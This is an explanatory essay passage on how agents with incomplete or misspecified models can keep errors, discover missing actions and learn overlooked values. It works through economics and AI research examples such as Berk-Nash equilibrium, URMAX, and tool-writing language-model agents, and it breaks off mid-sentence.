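A governor wants to reduce the number of cobras and considers paying a bounty for dead ones. His model leaves out the possibility that people will breed cobras to collect the money. The snake population can be 0, 1 or 2, and is 1 without a bounty. Each unit of population lowers his utility by 2, and a bounty lowers it by 1 if people hunt cobras to collect it. He expects the bounty to reduce the population to 0, giving him a utility of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing.

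He offers the bounty, people hunt and breed, and the population rises to 2. His utility is −2 × 2 − 1 = −5. His model gave this result zero probability, so he switches to a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty. This is also a steady state, but his beliefs are now correct.

The governor discovered his error because it made the action that would reveal it look attractive. The Aitions' error makes the action that would reveal it look disastrous. If the bounty had cost 3, the governor would have expected −3 from offering it, so he would never have offered it. He would have made the right choice while remaining wrong about breeding.

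The governor recovers more easily here than he might in practice, because he already has a model with breeding that he can adopt. A governor who had never thought of breeding would learn only that there were more snakes than he expected, and he might blame a mild winter and raise the bounty.

### An agent that never settles

A third agent chooses every day between a left and a right lever. It has two hypotheses. One is that the right lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the left 50%, and the other is the reverse. In fact, both levers give a reward 50% of the time.

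While the agent pulls the right lever, each success multiplies the odds in favour of "right is better" by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A success and a failure together cut the odds by a quarter. The agent eventually switches to the left lever, where the same thing happens in reverse, and it keeps switching forever. Both hypotheses allow successes and failures on either lever, so the agent can explain each individual result.

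This error does leave a trace. Since the agent always pulls the lever it thinks is better, it expects to succeed at least 62.5% of the time, or at least 250 times in 400 days. It will succeed about 200 times, which is more than five standard deviations too few. Updating never reveals the error, but comparing the total with the agent's prediction would.

### Leaving out the ritual one day in a hundred

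The Aitions' records contain no trace of the error, so they would have to act differently to create one. If they skipped the ritual at random on an average of 1 day in 100, they would have a 63% chance of skipping it at least once within 100 days and a 97% chance within a year. The first omission would settle the matter, because their model predicts that the sun won't rise that day.

The Aitions see no value in skipping the ritual for a day to see what happens. Suppose they discount the future by 1% a day, so that a utility of 1 tomorrow is worth 0.99 today. They value performing the ritual for ever at 9/0.01 = 900, and skipping it today and resuming tomorrow at 0 + 0.99 × 900 = 891. They are certain that the sun would not rise, so they expect to lose a sunrise and learn nothing. The expected loss is 9 at any discount rate, so caring more about the future would not change their decision.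 In fact, skipping the ritual once would lead them to give it up and enjoy a total of 10/0.01 = 1,000. The information is therefore worth 100 to them, but they can't recognise this because they can only estimate its value with the model that it would refute.

So the omission has to come from a slip, from an outsider or from a designer who made the agent omit actions at random. An omission is also much less informative when the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose the greenhouse controller sprays a tonic every day, believing that this raises the chance of a good day from 80% to 90%, when the chance is 90% either way. If it started with even odds that the tonic was useless, it would need about 125 days without the tonic, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that it was. At one omission in 100 days, that would take 34 years. More frequent omissions would shorten the wait, but they would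 also do more harm if the tonic did work as the controller believed.

### An agent that expects surprises

An agent with awareness of unawareness might omit the ritual without anyone making it do so. Suppose it gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of leading to something its models cannot explain, and estimates the total value of its future after such a surprise at v*. It then values an action at:

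VAL*(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (value of a if nothing surprising happens)

This "introspective" agent does not need to know what the surprise would be. Suppose that it expects no surprises from the ritual, and that its v* happens to equal the true value of discovering that the sun rises anyway. The table gives the smallest probability of a surprise at which it would omit the ritual:

| Daily discount | Value it expects from the ritual | True value of an omission | Smallest ξ that leads to an omission |
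|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Even with the right v*, an introspective agent stays stuck unless it is very patient or thinks a surprise fairly likely. The prospect of a surprise matters most when the known options are poor, so it matters less to the Aitions, who are doing well. The agent may also reduce ξ after a long run of uneventful mornings, although those mornings provide no evidence about omissions.

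A designer could avoid this by setting v* very high, but the agent might then skip a ritual that it needs. With a 1% discount, a ξ of 1% and a v* of 2,000, the agent values omitting the ritual at 902 and performing it at 900. If the sunrise really did depend on the ritual, the agent would lose a sunrise and find nothing unexpected. It would skip the ritual again the next day unless it had reduced its ξ for omissions.

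### Other ways an error can stay hidden

In the ritual, the agent avoids the action that would prove it wrong. An error can also survive when the agent takes actions that seem informative, if two models predict the same results for all of them. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of a government that chooses the inflation rate and observes unemployment. Unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government thinks that inflation itself reduces unemployment.

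Suppose that unemployment U is 5% when inflation e meets expectations, and falls by half a point for every point of surprise. If the public expects 2.5% inflation, then:

U = 5 − 0.5 × (e − 2.5) = 6.25 − 0.5 × e

The government fits a straight line to its data and estimates unemployment as 6.25 − 0.5 × e, where e is inflation. This is exactly right as long as the public's expectations stay the same, so even large chance variation in inflation will not expose the error. The error also does no harm while the government takes those expectations as given, because it would choose the same policy with the correct model. The error would do harm if the public would believe a promise of zero inflation. The government would decide against making that promise because its model predicts 6.25% unemployment, when the true figure would be 5%.

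A model can also be accurate in the situations the agent has met and inaccurate elsewhere. Another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a worker who pays a progressive tax but thinks that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate. Suppose she earns about 40,000, pays about 8,000 in tax, and keeps 60% of any extra income. She learns the correct 40% rate at her own income, so she chooses the right amount of work. If the tax rises with the square of income, the true bill on 80,000 is 32,000, but her model predicts 24,000. She could not have detected this error from her own records before she considered a much better-paid job.

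An agent can miss an error in its model when it treats everything the model gets wrong as random noise. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who sees a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then sees a second performance. The two performances are independent, so the feedback makes no difference. But a bad performance is usually followed by a better one, and a good performance by a worse one. The instructor assumes that students repeat their first performance, apart from noise and the effect of feedback, and therefore credits criticism with the improvements and blames praise for the declines.

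Esponda and Pouzo assume that dishonest feedback damages the instructor's reputation in proportion to how far the performance was from average. If the damage is 2 for each standard deviation, their equations imply that the instructor will end up criticising about 81% of performances, although the best policy is to criticise half. The instructor will believe that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by 1.43. These figures match the average change in each group, but the remaining errors are not random. Among the students who were criticised, for example, the instructor's model predicts too little improvement for the worst and too much for the best. If the model had one more term, for how much of the first performance carries over to the second, the instructor would learn that none of it does.

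### Statistics the agent never records

The instructor could have found that pattern in the data by looking for it. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, study agents that miss such patterns because they attend only to what their model treats as useful. The paper assumes that agents can observe what would have happened under every action, so a lack of experiments cannot explain their mistakes.

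The main example is a patient who takes medicine for colds. Suppose she recovers quickly from 60% of her colds with or without the medicine, but is certain that without it she would recover quickly from only 30%. A quick recovery is worth 10 to her and the medicine costs 2. She records her recoveries with the medicine, learns the 60%, and concludes that a dose is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. So she keeps buying it and loses 2 on every cold. She may have a friend who never takes the medicine and recovers just as fast, but she does not track the friend's recoveries because she thinks she already knows the recovery rate without it.

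A smaller error would do her less harm. If she believed that she recovered quickly from 50% of colds without the medicine, she would value a dose at 1 and stop buying it. If she were unsure of the figure, she would track it and learn the true one. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning, because the agent collects data to make a decision within its model and happens to discover from them that the model is wrong.

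Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also prove that an agent that records only what its model requires never notices an event it considered impossible, because it has no reason to distinguish that event from one it expected. The Aitions' experiment of omitting the ritual therefore works only if they record whether the sun rose that day. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that such selective recording is unrealistic for dramatic events, since people would notice a mushroom cloud even if they had no idea what it was. It is more plausible for a pattern spread over many unremarkable events, like the patient's recoveries.

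Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite evidence of this from outside the theory. Research found that Indonesian seaweed farmers persistently failed to choose the best pod size, despite having plenty of data from which to learn it. The economist Steven Levitt identified a bagel seller's pricing mistake from exactly the same data that the seller had.

A program can store data more easily than a patient can attend to it, but its designer still decides what it stores. If the greenhouse controller logs only the number of failed trays each month, it cannot later check whether the failed trays were side by side. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues find that overly coarse categories tend to last longer than overly fine ones, because an agent that draws an unnecessary distinction collects the data that show it to be unnecessary. Logging raw events is therefore safer than logging summaries.

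### Beliefs that fit the agent's own behaviour

In game theory, the ritual is a self-confirming equilibrium with one player. Each player in such an equilibrium makes the best choice given their beliefs, but those beliefs have to be correct only about the consequences of the actions that the players take, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs about the consequences of every action.

Esponda and Pouzo's Berk-Nash equilibrium also allows beliefs to be wrong about actions the player does take. The player chooses the best action given its beliefs, and gives probability only to the hypotheses that fit best among those its model allows. For one player with no private information, the misfit of a hypothesis θ is:

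K(θ) = Σ σ(x) × D(x, θ)

Here σ(x) is the share of the time that the player takes action x, and D(x, θ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of x's results and the one θ predicts. An action that the player never takes has zero weight, so the data do not constrain beliefs about it. The definition extends Berk's result about wrong models to agents whose choices affect their data. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind. In one such equilibrium, the agent with two levers pulls each lever half the time and considers its hypotheses equally likely.

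In their example of a monopolist, the error is easy to see for anyone who looks. The monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. Sales at either price vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1. The monopolist thinks demand follows a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line through both true points has a = 42 and b = 4, which are both outside those ranges.

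If the monopolist always charged 2, the best-fitting line would predict sales of 10 at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist would try that price. If it always charged 10, every line that fitted would make 2 look more profitable. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 one time in 36. It believes that expected sales are 40 minus 10/3 times the price, which makes the expected revenue 66.7 at either price. Each time it charges 10, it expects sales of 6.7 and gets about 2, a miss of nearly five standard deviations. The monopolist updates correctly on this evidence, but its model excludes the true demand line.

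More checking would help the monopolist, but the Aitions would find no error in their records however long they checked, so they have to try something else.

### Which errors last

An agent will not necessarily end up in a Berk-Nash equilibrium just because that equilibrium exists. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2022) shows that only a narrower class, called uniform, can be the long-run outcome. An equilibrium that is also strict in the paper's sense is very likely to be the outcome for some initial beliefs, so an agent's initial beliefs can determine which error it keeps.

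Errors can persist even when agents compete. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, study successive generations of agents, each of which learns from the data of the one before. Models that lead to better actions become more common, so an error can survive even when a mutation produces a model that fits the data better, because that model may lead to a worse action. For example, suppose that every greenhouse controller chooses watering, and that a new controller predicts the results of watering more accurately but greatly overestimates those of heating. It will switch to heating, lose trays, and disappear, while the controllers that predict the results of watering less accurately remain.

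*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) explains that Fudenberg and Lanzani's local mutations only add possibilities to a model. When there is no uncertainty about how others will act, a rival model produced this way cannot displace one that includes the truth, because the rival ends up with the same correct beliefs and does equally well. To displace the correct model, a rival must rule out something that model allows.

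A rival can gain from ruling out some possibilities when it plays against others. In the same work, some newcomers have an "illusion of control", and their rational opponents do best by adapting to them, so the newcomers earn as much as a player who could commit to a move before anyone else. The earlier *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) finds that the ability to learn from data widens the scope for mistaken models to invade a population of correct ones. A designer who tests several programs and keeps the highest scorer is running this sort of selection process, and may keep a program whose model is wrong.

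### An agent inside its own world

The Aitions could have held the true model, since it differs from theirs in only one equation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes agents that have no room for a true model. It compares Alexei, who plays a video game and can keep every possible game in his head, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include every detail of Emmy herself, and that part alone would be as big as she is, leaving no room for the rest.

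There are obstacles besides size. Suppose Emmy wants to draw an accurate map of a road still under construction, and the builders will look at her map and make sure the road doesn't match it. Whatever she draws will be wrong, because the route depends partly on her map.

Even if none of her hypotheses is true, Emmy can still predict well in one respect. If she starts by giving a hypothesis a probability of 1%, her total prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability she gave to each event, will exceed that hypothesis's total by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that without a true hypothesis, she may be wrong about hidden quantities and about what causes what. The Aitions, for example, predict every sunrise correctly but are wrong about its cause.

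AIXI, the theoretical agent built on Solomonoff's prior, also has this difficulty. According to Demski and Garrabrant, all the known results about how well it acts assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that commonly alleged failures of AIXI as an embedded agent do occur. They work mainly with a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

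An agent that reasons about itself can also reason its way into something like the ritual. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of what each choice would lead to, and takes the $5 if it proves that doing so leads to more money. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

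Suppose that P has a proof. The agent would find it and take the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves P and takes the $5 if it has enough time, so thinking for longer produces the error. Because it never takes the $10, it gets no evidence against its belief.

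An agent smaller than the world can still have a true model of it. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. Such an agent can compare its true hypothesis with the data only roughly.

Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory, is one response to the lack of a true hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent values each action by its lowest expected value over the set. For example, the greenhouse controller might hypothesize that, whatever else is going on, watering leaves an average of 26 to 38 healthy trays and heating leaves 30 to 37. It would choose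 heating, which guarantees an average of at least 30. The guarantee holds even if there is a fungus or a blocked water line that the controller is unaware of, as long as the true averages are within those ranges.

If a fungus leaves only 20 healthy trays after heating, the hypothesis is false and the guarantee fails. So the theory also needs a true hypothesis, though it can be incomplete. The theory's caution can also keep an error in place. Suppose the Aitions' only hypothesis is that the sun always rises after the ritual and that anything might happen without it. Unlike their old model, this hypothesis is true. But the worst result of skipping the ritual is still a day without sun, so they value skipping it at 891 and performing it at 900, and they perform it again the next morning.

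## Searching for actions the agent has never considered

The Aitions knew they could skip their ritual and chose not to. The greenhouse controller never chooses whether to open the roof vent, because opening the vent is not among the options it compares.

An agent can notice a missing state more easily than a missing action. Suppose the controller's model covers temperatures from 5 to 35 degrees, and a faulty heater takes the greenhouse to 41. The thermometer reading matches nothing in the model, so the controller can tell that the state is new. This works only if its sensors can distinguish the new state from the old ones, which they can't do for a fungus. But an action the agent never takes produces no reading, so a month of watering produces the same readings whether or not the greenhouse has a vent.

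### Arriving in an unknown state

*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes what an agent could do when it reaches a state it did not know existed. The agent learns by trial and error over many episodes, which all have the same length and starting state. For every state it knows, it keeps an estimate of the reward it can still collect from there. It gives a new state the average of these estimates, then corrects that figure on later visits. If three known states have estimates of 4, 6 and 8, a new state starts at 6.

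The method needs estimates that start too high, because an agent keeps returning to a state it overrates until it learns better, but may abandon one it underrates. Zhu and colleagues show that the average value of the known states is a high enough estimate if, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than that average. They call this the homeland condition and compare the agent to a spacecraft that leaves a home planet it has explored. But the condition amounts to assuming that the agent already knows one of the best states, since any state better than all the known ones would also be better than their average. It therefore excludes the discoveries an explorer would most like to make.

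Zhu and colleagues measure success by regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with an agent that followed the best policy from the start. For S states, A actions, T episodes and H steps in each episode, they prove that regret is, with high probability, at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

ignoring constants and logarithms. This grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The first two terms also appear in the bound for the algorithm they adapted, which knows every state from the beginning. The third is the extra cost of starting unaware. It is no larger than the first only if H ≤ A/S, which requires at least as many actions as states. With 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, it is about 14 times as large as the first.

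The proof also assumes that every action, taken in any state, has some chance of leading to every other state. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps and an allowed failure probability of 5%, that chance must be at least 0.4%, so there can be no more than 244 states. Under this assumption, the agent soon reaches the states it does not know about. But many real states can be reached only through particular actions. The controller will never find out what rain does to seedlings under an open vent, because it would have to open the vent, an action it has never considered. Zhu and colleagues keep the list of actions fixed, even in new states, so their method cannot help the controller discover that action.

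### An action that looks for other actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of its next state and its reward. In the extended model, the agent can be unaware of some actions, and it has an extra action called explore. Exploring leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action that the agent can use from then on. In chess, for example, exploring means thinking about the position, which takes time whether or not the player finds a new move.

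The discovery function D(j, t) describes how hard the search is. It gives the probability that the next attempt reveals a new action if j actions remain to be found and the last t − 1 attempts have failed. Its shape depends on the problem:

- Someone looking for the power button on a new phone has only a limited surface to search, so each failure raises the chance that the next place is the right one.
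- An agent that tries commands at random, without keeping track of which ones it has tried, has the same chance every time.
- A mathematician looking for a proof may grow less hopeful with every failure.

Suppose the greenhouse controller has 20 untested commands, and one of them opens the vent. If the controller picks a command at random each time, D(1, t) is always 1/20, and it needs 90 attempts to bring the chance of missing the vent below 1%. If it crosses off each command it tries, D(1, t) rises from 1/20 to 1/19 and so on, and it finds the vent within 20 attempts.

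### How much searching is enough

If one action remains to be found, the chance of still not having found it after t attempts is the product

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t))

If D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9 and the third with probability 1/16. The chance of having missed the action is then 3/4 after one attempt, 2/3 after two and 5/8 after three. After t attempts it is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is always above 1/2. An agent that initially gave a 50% probability to there being an undiscovered action would therefore never lower that probability below 1/3, however many searches failed.

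The table compares this with three other discovery functions. The first three columns of figures give the chance that the agent has still missed the action.

| D(1, t) | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | Attempts needed for under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 | 44 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 0.99% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 − ln(t + 1)/ln(t + 2) | 28% | 15% | 10% | About 10³⁰ |
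| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% | No number is enough |

What separates the last row from the others is the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts. In the last row the sum is about 0.645, while in the others it grows without limit. In a longer version of their paper, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) explain why the sum matters. Write Σ for the sum over the attempts made so far, and let c be a number below 1 that no D(1, t) exceeds. Then:

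(1 − c)^(Σ/c) ≤ chance of missing the action ≤ e^(−Σ)

If the sum stays finite, the left side stays above zero, so some chance of failure always remains. For the last row of the table, the two sides are 0.476 and 0.525, and the true limit of one half lies between them. If the sum grows without limit, the right side shrinks to zero, and an agent that keeps searching will almost certainly find the action.

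Halpern and colleagues turn this into two theorems. If every D(1, t) is below 1 and their sum is finite, no algorithm can guarantee a reward close to the best possible. Requiring D(1, t) to stay below 1 excludes cases like the controller that crosses off commands, where success is certain after a finite number of attempts. The result holds even if the agent knows how many actions are missing and what reward the best one would bring. For example, a mathematician may know exactly how valuable a proof of a famous conjecture would be and still never find one.

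If the sum is infinite, the URMAX algorithm learns to act almost as well as possible. It extends RMAX, an earlier algorithm that assigns the largest possible reward to any action it has not tried often enough, and therefore tries it. URMAX does the same for exploring. In each state, it explores until the sum of D(1, t) reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With a single state, a δ of 4% and a D of 0.1, that takes 47 attempts. With 100 states, it takes 93 attempts in each state. URMAX then stops exploring there by setting the reward for it to minus infinity.

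The speed of URMAX depends on how fast the sum grows. If the sum grows at least as fast as a multiple of the logarithm of t, as in the first two rows of the table, URMAX takes polynomial time. In the second row, reducing the agent's chance of missing the action from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many attempts. In the third row, the same reduction takes around 10³⁰¹ attempts instead of 10³⁰.

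URMAX does not need the number of states or actions or the highest reward as input. It starts with low guesses for these values and keeps raising them and recalculating, so it never formally finishes. At some point it reaches the right values and performs well from then on, but the agent and its designer may not know when this has happened.

### What the agent has to know before it starts

Unlike the greenhouse controller, the agent in this model must realise that it may be unaware of some actions, and it must know the discovery function. If it didn't suspect that actions were missing, it would have no reason to explore. Piermont calls an agent without this suspicion naively unaware. Halpern and colleagues leave this case out because the missing actions cannot enter into such an agent's decisions.

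Halpern and colleagues describe D as the agent's own probability of finding something, so it may be wrong. Suppose an agent believes that D(1, t) is always 0.1, when it is really 1/(t + 1)². After 44 failures, the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that it would have missed an existing action, but the true figure is 51%. The failures alone cannot correct this belief, because a long run of them could mean either that there is nothing to find or that finding it is very difficult. A log of earlier discoveries would help, if it also recorded how many attempts each one took.

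D also depends on where the agent looks. A first-time player of a video game may press every combination of arrow keys without considering that the game also responds to eye movements through the webcam. If the player explores only the keys, the chance of finding an eye movement is zero on every attempt, so the sum is also zero and more searching of the keys won't help. URMAX therefore works best when the designer can describe in advance the whole space that contains the missing actions.

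### A robot that learns to walk

In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) used URMAX on a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints. The robot had to get from the centre of a round arena to the edge, 5 metres away. An action was a sequence of four postures, each set by six leg and ankle joints. With three positions per joint, there are (3⁶)⁴, or about 282 billion, potential actions. Most of them make the robot fall over, and at the start it did not know which ones would move it and leave it standing.

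In 24 hours of random testing, the robot found 89 useful actions and combined some of them into stable ways of walking. A coarser version with two positions per joint has only about 17 million potential actions, and the robot found 131 useful ones, though its best gait was slower. Hints from a human expert raised the number to 180. The fastest gait moved the robot backwards at about 0.08 metres a second, roughly a quarter of the best speed known for this model.

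Rong and colleagues also tried two simpler methods for 24 hours each. Random sequences of actions never produced a stable gait, and the robot fell within 0.34 metres. Repeating one useful action over and over produced a single stable gait, less than a tenth as fast as the best one from URMAX. URMAX did better in these comparisons, but Rong and colleagues ran each of its versions only once, so we can't tell how much the results vary.

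The robot was unaware of actions only in a limited sense, because its designers had already decided which joints mattered and how finely to divide their movements. A program could have listed all 282 billion sequences, but the robot had to find out which were worth considering.

### Signs that an action is missing

An agent may have reason to suspect that it is missing an action before it explores, for example if it knows that a certain level of reward is possible but its own actions don't reach it. Suppose the controller knows that 39 healthy trays out of 40 are possible in its greenhouse, but neither watering nor heating has ever averaged more than 37. If it has tried both in every combination, and often enough to trust the averages, it can conclude that something else must produce the other two trays. This inference requires a figure that some action actually reaches. Falling short of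 40 out of 40 wouldn't show that an action is missing, because there may be no way to save every tray. Knowing that an action is missing also doesn't make it easier to find, since the impossibility result above holds for an agent that knows this.

Another agent's success can serve the same purpose. If a second controller with the same seedlings loses two fewer trays a month, it may have an option that the first one lacks, or it may be choosing better between watering and heating. Comparing their records can help to show which. If both used the same amounts of water and heat on the same days, the second controller isn't choosing better between them, so either it has an extra action or the greenhouses differ in some way.

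An agent can also discover an action through a side effect of something it does for another reason. For example, the controller's log records a drop in temperature after the yearly test of the vent motor. A program could search the log for readings that changed after a command that is not on the list of options. This search would find the vent with almost no extra work, because the yearly test has already produced the data. It would miss any effect that the sensors don't measure and any command that the controller has never given.

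### When to stop searching

URMAX searches until it is unlikely to have missed anything, however much effort that takes. This makes sense for an agent with an endless future, because even a small improvement eventually outweighs the effort of finding it. An agent with a limited future has to weigh the effort of another attempt against what it might gain.

Suppose each attempt costs the controller one healthy tray, and a better action would save 100 trays over the remaining life of the greenhouse. Let p be its current probability that there is such an action. Another attempt is worth making as long as

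p × D × 100 > 1

If D is 0.1, this holds while p is above 10%. A controller that starts at 50% should give up after 21 failures, less than half as many as URMAX would require. If D is 1/(t + 1)², it should give up after five, when it still puts the probability of a better action at 37%. So an agent can be right to stop searching even when, by its own estimate, it is quite likely to be missing something. Its designer should have it record this probability, because otherwise a later user may assume from the end of the search that the list of actions is complete.

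Stopping the search can go badly wrong if the agent does not know how many actions there might be. Halpern and colleagues normally assume that actions are easier to find when there are more of them, but they also give an example where they are harder to find, as when a simple machine has all its functions on the front panel and a complicated one hides them in menus. In the example, the chance of finding a new action on attempt t when j are undiscovered is D(j, t) = 1/(t + j), so the chance of finding none of them in t attempts is j/(t + j). An agent that knows there are at most 10 can stop after 990 failures with at most a 1% risk of having missed them all. Without such a limit, 990 failures are very weak evidence that there is nothing to find, since an agent facing 8,910 undiscovered actions would have a 90% chance of the same result. The best action in the example gives a larger reward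 the more actions there are, so an agent that stops could be getting an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward available.

Even a well-chosen stopping point holds only while the equipment stays the same. If the owner installs a fan, the controller's earlier failures provide no evidence about it, so the controller should start searching again.

### Agents that write their own tools and skills

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses steps for software to carry out. Such agents can create new actions for themselves by writing programs, but *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) notes that most frameworks for building them provide either a fixed set of tools or no lasting store of actions. Researchers distinguish tools, which do one thing through a fixed interface, from skills. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes a skill as a reusable procedure that also specifies when it applies, when it ends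 and how to call it.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, built an agent that repairs faults in software. It starts with nothing but a command line and can write further tools as short scripts while it works. In one task, which involved a file format for library records, it wrote a program that displayed the records in readable form. On 500 problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, writing tools raised the share it solved with each of four models:

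| Model | Command line only | With its own tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

The agent solved between 16 and 24 more of the 500 problems, depending on the model. It made one attempt at each problem, so chance may account for part of any single difference, but the agent improved with all four models. The average cost per problem stayed about the same for three of the models and rose from $0.56 to $0.68 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

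The agent did not make good use of this ability unprompted, so Xia and colleagues had to add a message after every step asking it to consider whether a new tool would help. The message supplies no new concept and names no particular tool. Like the explore action in the model of Halpern and colleagues, it has the agent decide at each step whether to look for new actions.

Experiments in which agents write skills before starting work have had worse results. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks in fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and checked the results automatically. Each agent worked either without skills or with skills written by people. In three set-ups, the agent also wrote its own skills and then solved the task with only those. The table gives the share of tasks passed. The middle column is calculated from the differences reported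 in the paper.

| Set-up | No skills | Agent's own skills | Skills written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents could use good skills when they had them, but they did worse with skills they had written themselves than with none. Li and colleagues found three reasons in the run records. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written. Writing them also took effort away from the task. And some of the skills it did use contained errors written with confidence.

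Timing may explain much of the contrast with Live-SWE-agent. Xia and colleagues argue against making all the tools at the start, because an agent learns what it needs by working on the problem. An agent that writes a tool partway through also tests it immediately by running it. However, the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, and neither varied the timing alone.

*SkillCraft* (2026) finds that agents that save and reuse skills solve more tasks with less computation. Models whose attempts to run a skill succeeded more often also tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.65). This doesn't show that reliable skills cause success, since a stronger model would probably do better at both. Weaker models tended to combine tools into skills even when a task didn't call for it.

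An invented action is therefore only a candidate until the agent has tried it. URMAX tests each new action by repeating it many times before relying on an estimate of the results. A language model connected to the greenhouse could easily write a routine that opens the vent for ten minutes whenever the temperature passes 30 degrees. It would still have to run the routine on several hot days, and compare the seedlings with those from similar days without it, before it knew whether the routine belonged on its list.

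## Finding values the agent's objective leaves out

The greenhouse controller could discover the roof vent, learn exactly what it does, and still keep the neighbours awake with its night lights. Whether it can find out that their sleep matters depends on where its proper objective comes from. The source may be a reward someone gives it, or the wishes of the people it serves, which it must infer from their behaviour. An agent may also have ultimate values of its own, which it cannot check against an external reward or anyone else's wishes.

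### Rewards that contradict each other

Suppose the owner gives the controller a score every month, and the controller tries to learn what earns a high one. It describes each month by the number of healthy trays. May and June both have 38 healthy trays, but the score is 10 in May and 4 in June. A reward function assigns one number to each description, so no function of the tray count can fit both months. If the owner follows a fixed rule, the rule must depend on something the controller does not represent. Here, she takes off six points when the neighbours complain.

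Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, built a learning agent that uses such contradictions. From each reward it receives, the agent infers that at least one state matching its current description gives that reward. This remains true even if the agent later describes states in more detail. When no function of the variables it knows about can fit all these inferences, it asks an expert to name another variable. In one test, the agent works in a factory and initially believes that its only goal is to connect two widgets. But the reward is higher when the product has the quality that the factory ordered, so two connected pairs can earn different rewards. The agent learned to act almost optimally in this problem, which has 774,144 combinations of state and action.

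The number of different rewards for the same tray count sets a minimum on how many yes-or-no features are missing, but does not identify them. Two different rewards require at least one more feature. Five require at least three, because two features have only four combinations.

Innes and Lascarides assume that rewards follow a fixed rule and involve no chance. A controller that allows for chance can explain scores of 10 and 4 as random variation around 7. If it knows in advance that the standard deviation is 1, it should expect two months to differ by six points or more only about 2 times in 100,000. If it estimates the standard deviation from the same two scores, it gets 3 and finds nothing odd. A longer record can still reveal a pattern, as the positions of failed trays can. If six scores of 10 precede six scores of 4, independent noise is a poor explanation, because only 7 of the 924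 possible orders keep the low scores together. But that pattern may only mean that the owner changed her rule halfway through the year.

There is no contradiction if the missing feature is always the same in months that look alike. If the lights burn every night and the neighbours complain every month, every month with 38 healthy trays scores 4, and the controller concludes that 38 trays are worth 4. Innes and Lascarides prove that their agent eventually learns the right reward for every state it can reach with the actions it knows. But a controller that has never considered switching off the lights may never reach a quiet month, so being unaware of an action can keep an agent from discovering a value. If the owner ignores the complaints when she sets the scores, the scores will also fit the tray counts perfectly.

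### Inferring what people want from their choices

Often nobody can write down a scoring rule, so designers have the agent infer people's objectives from their behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones:

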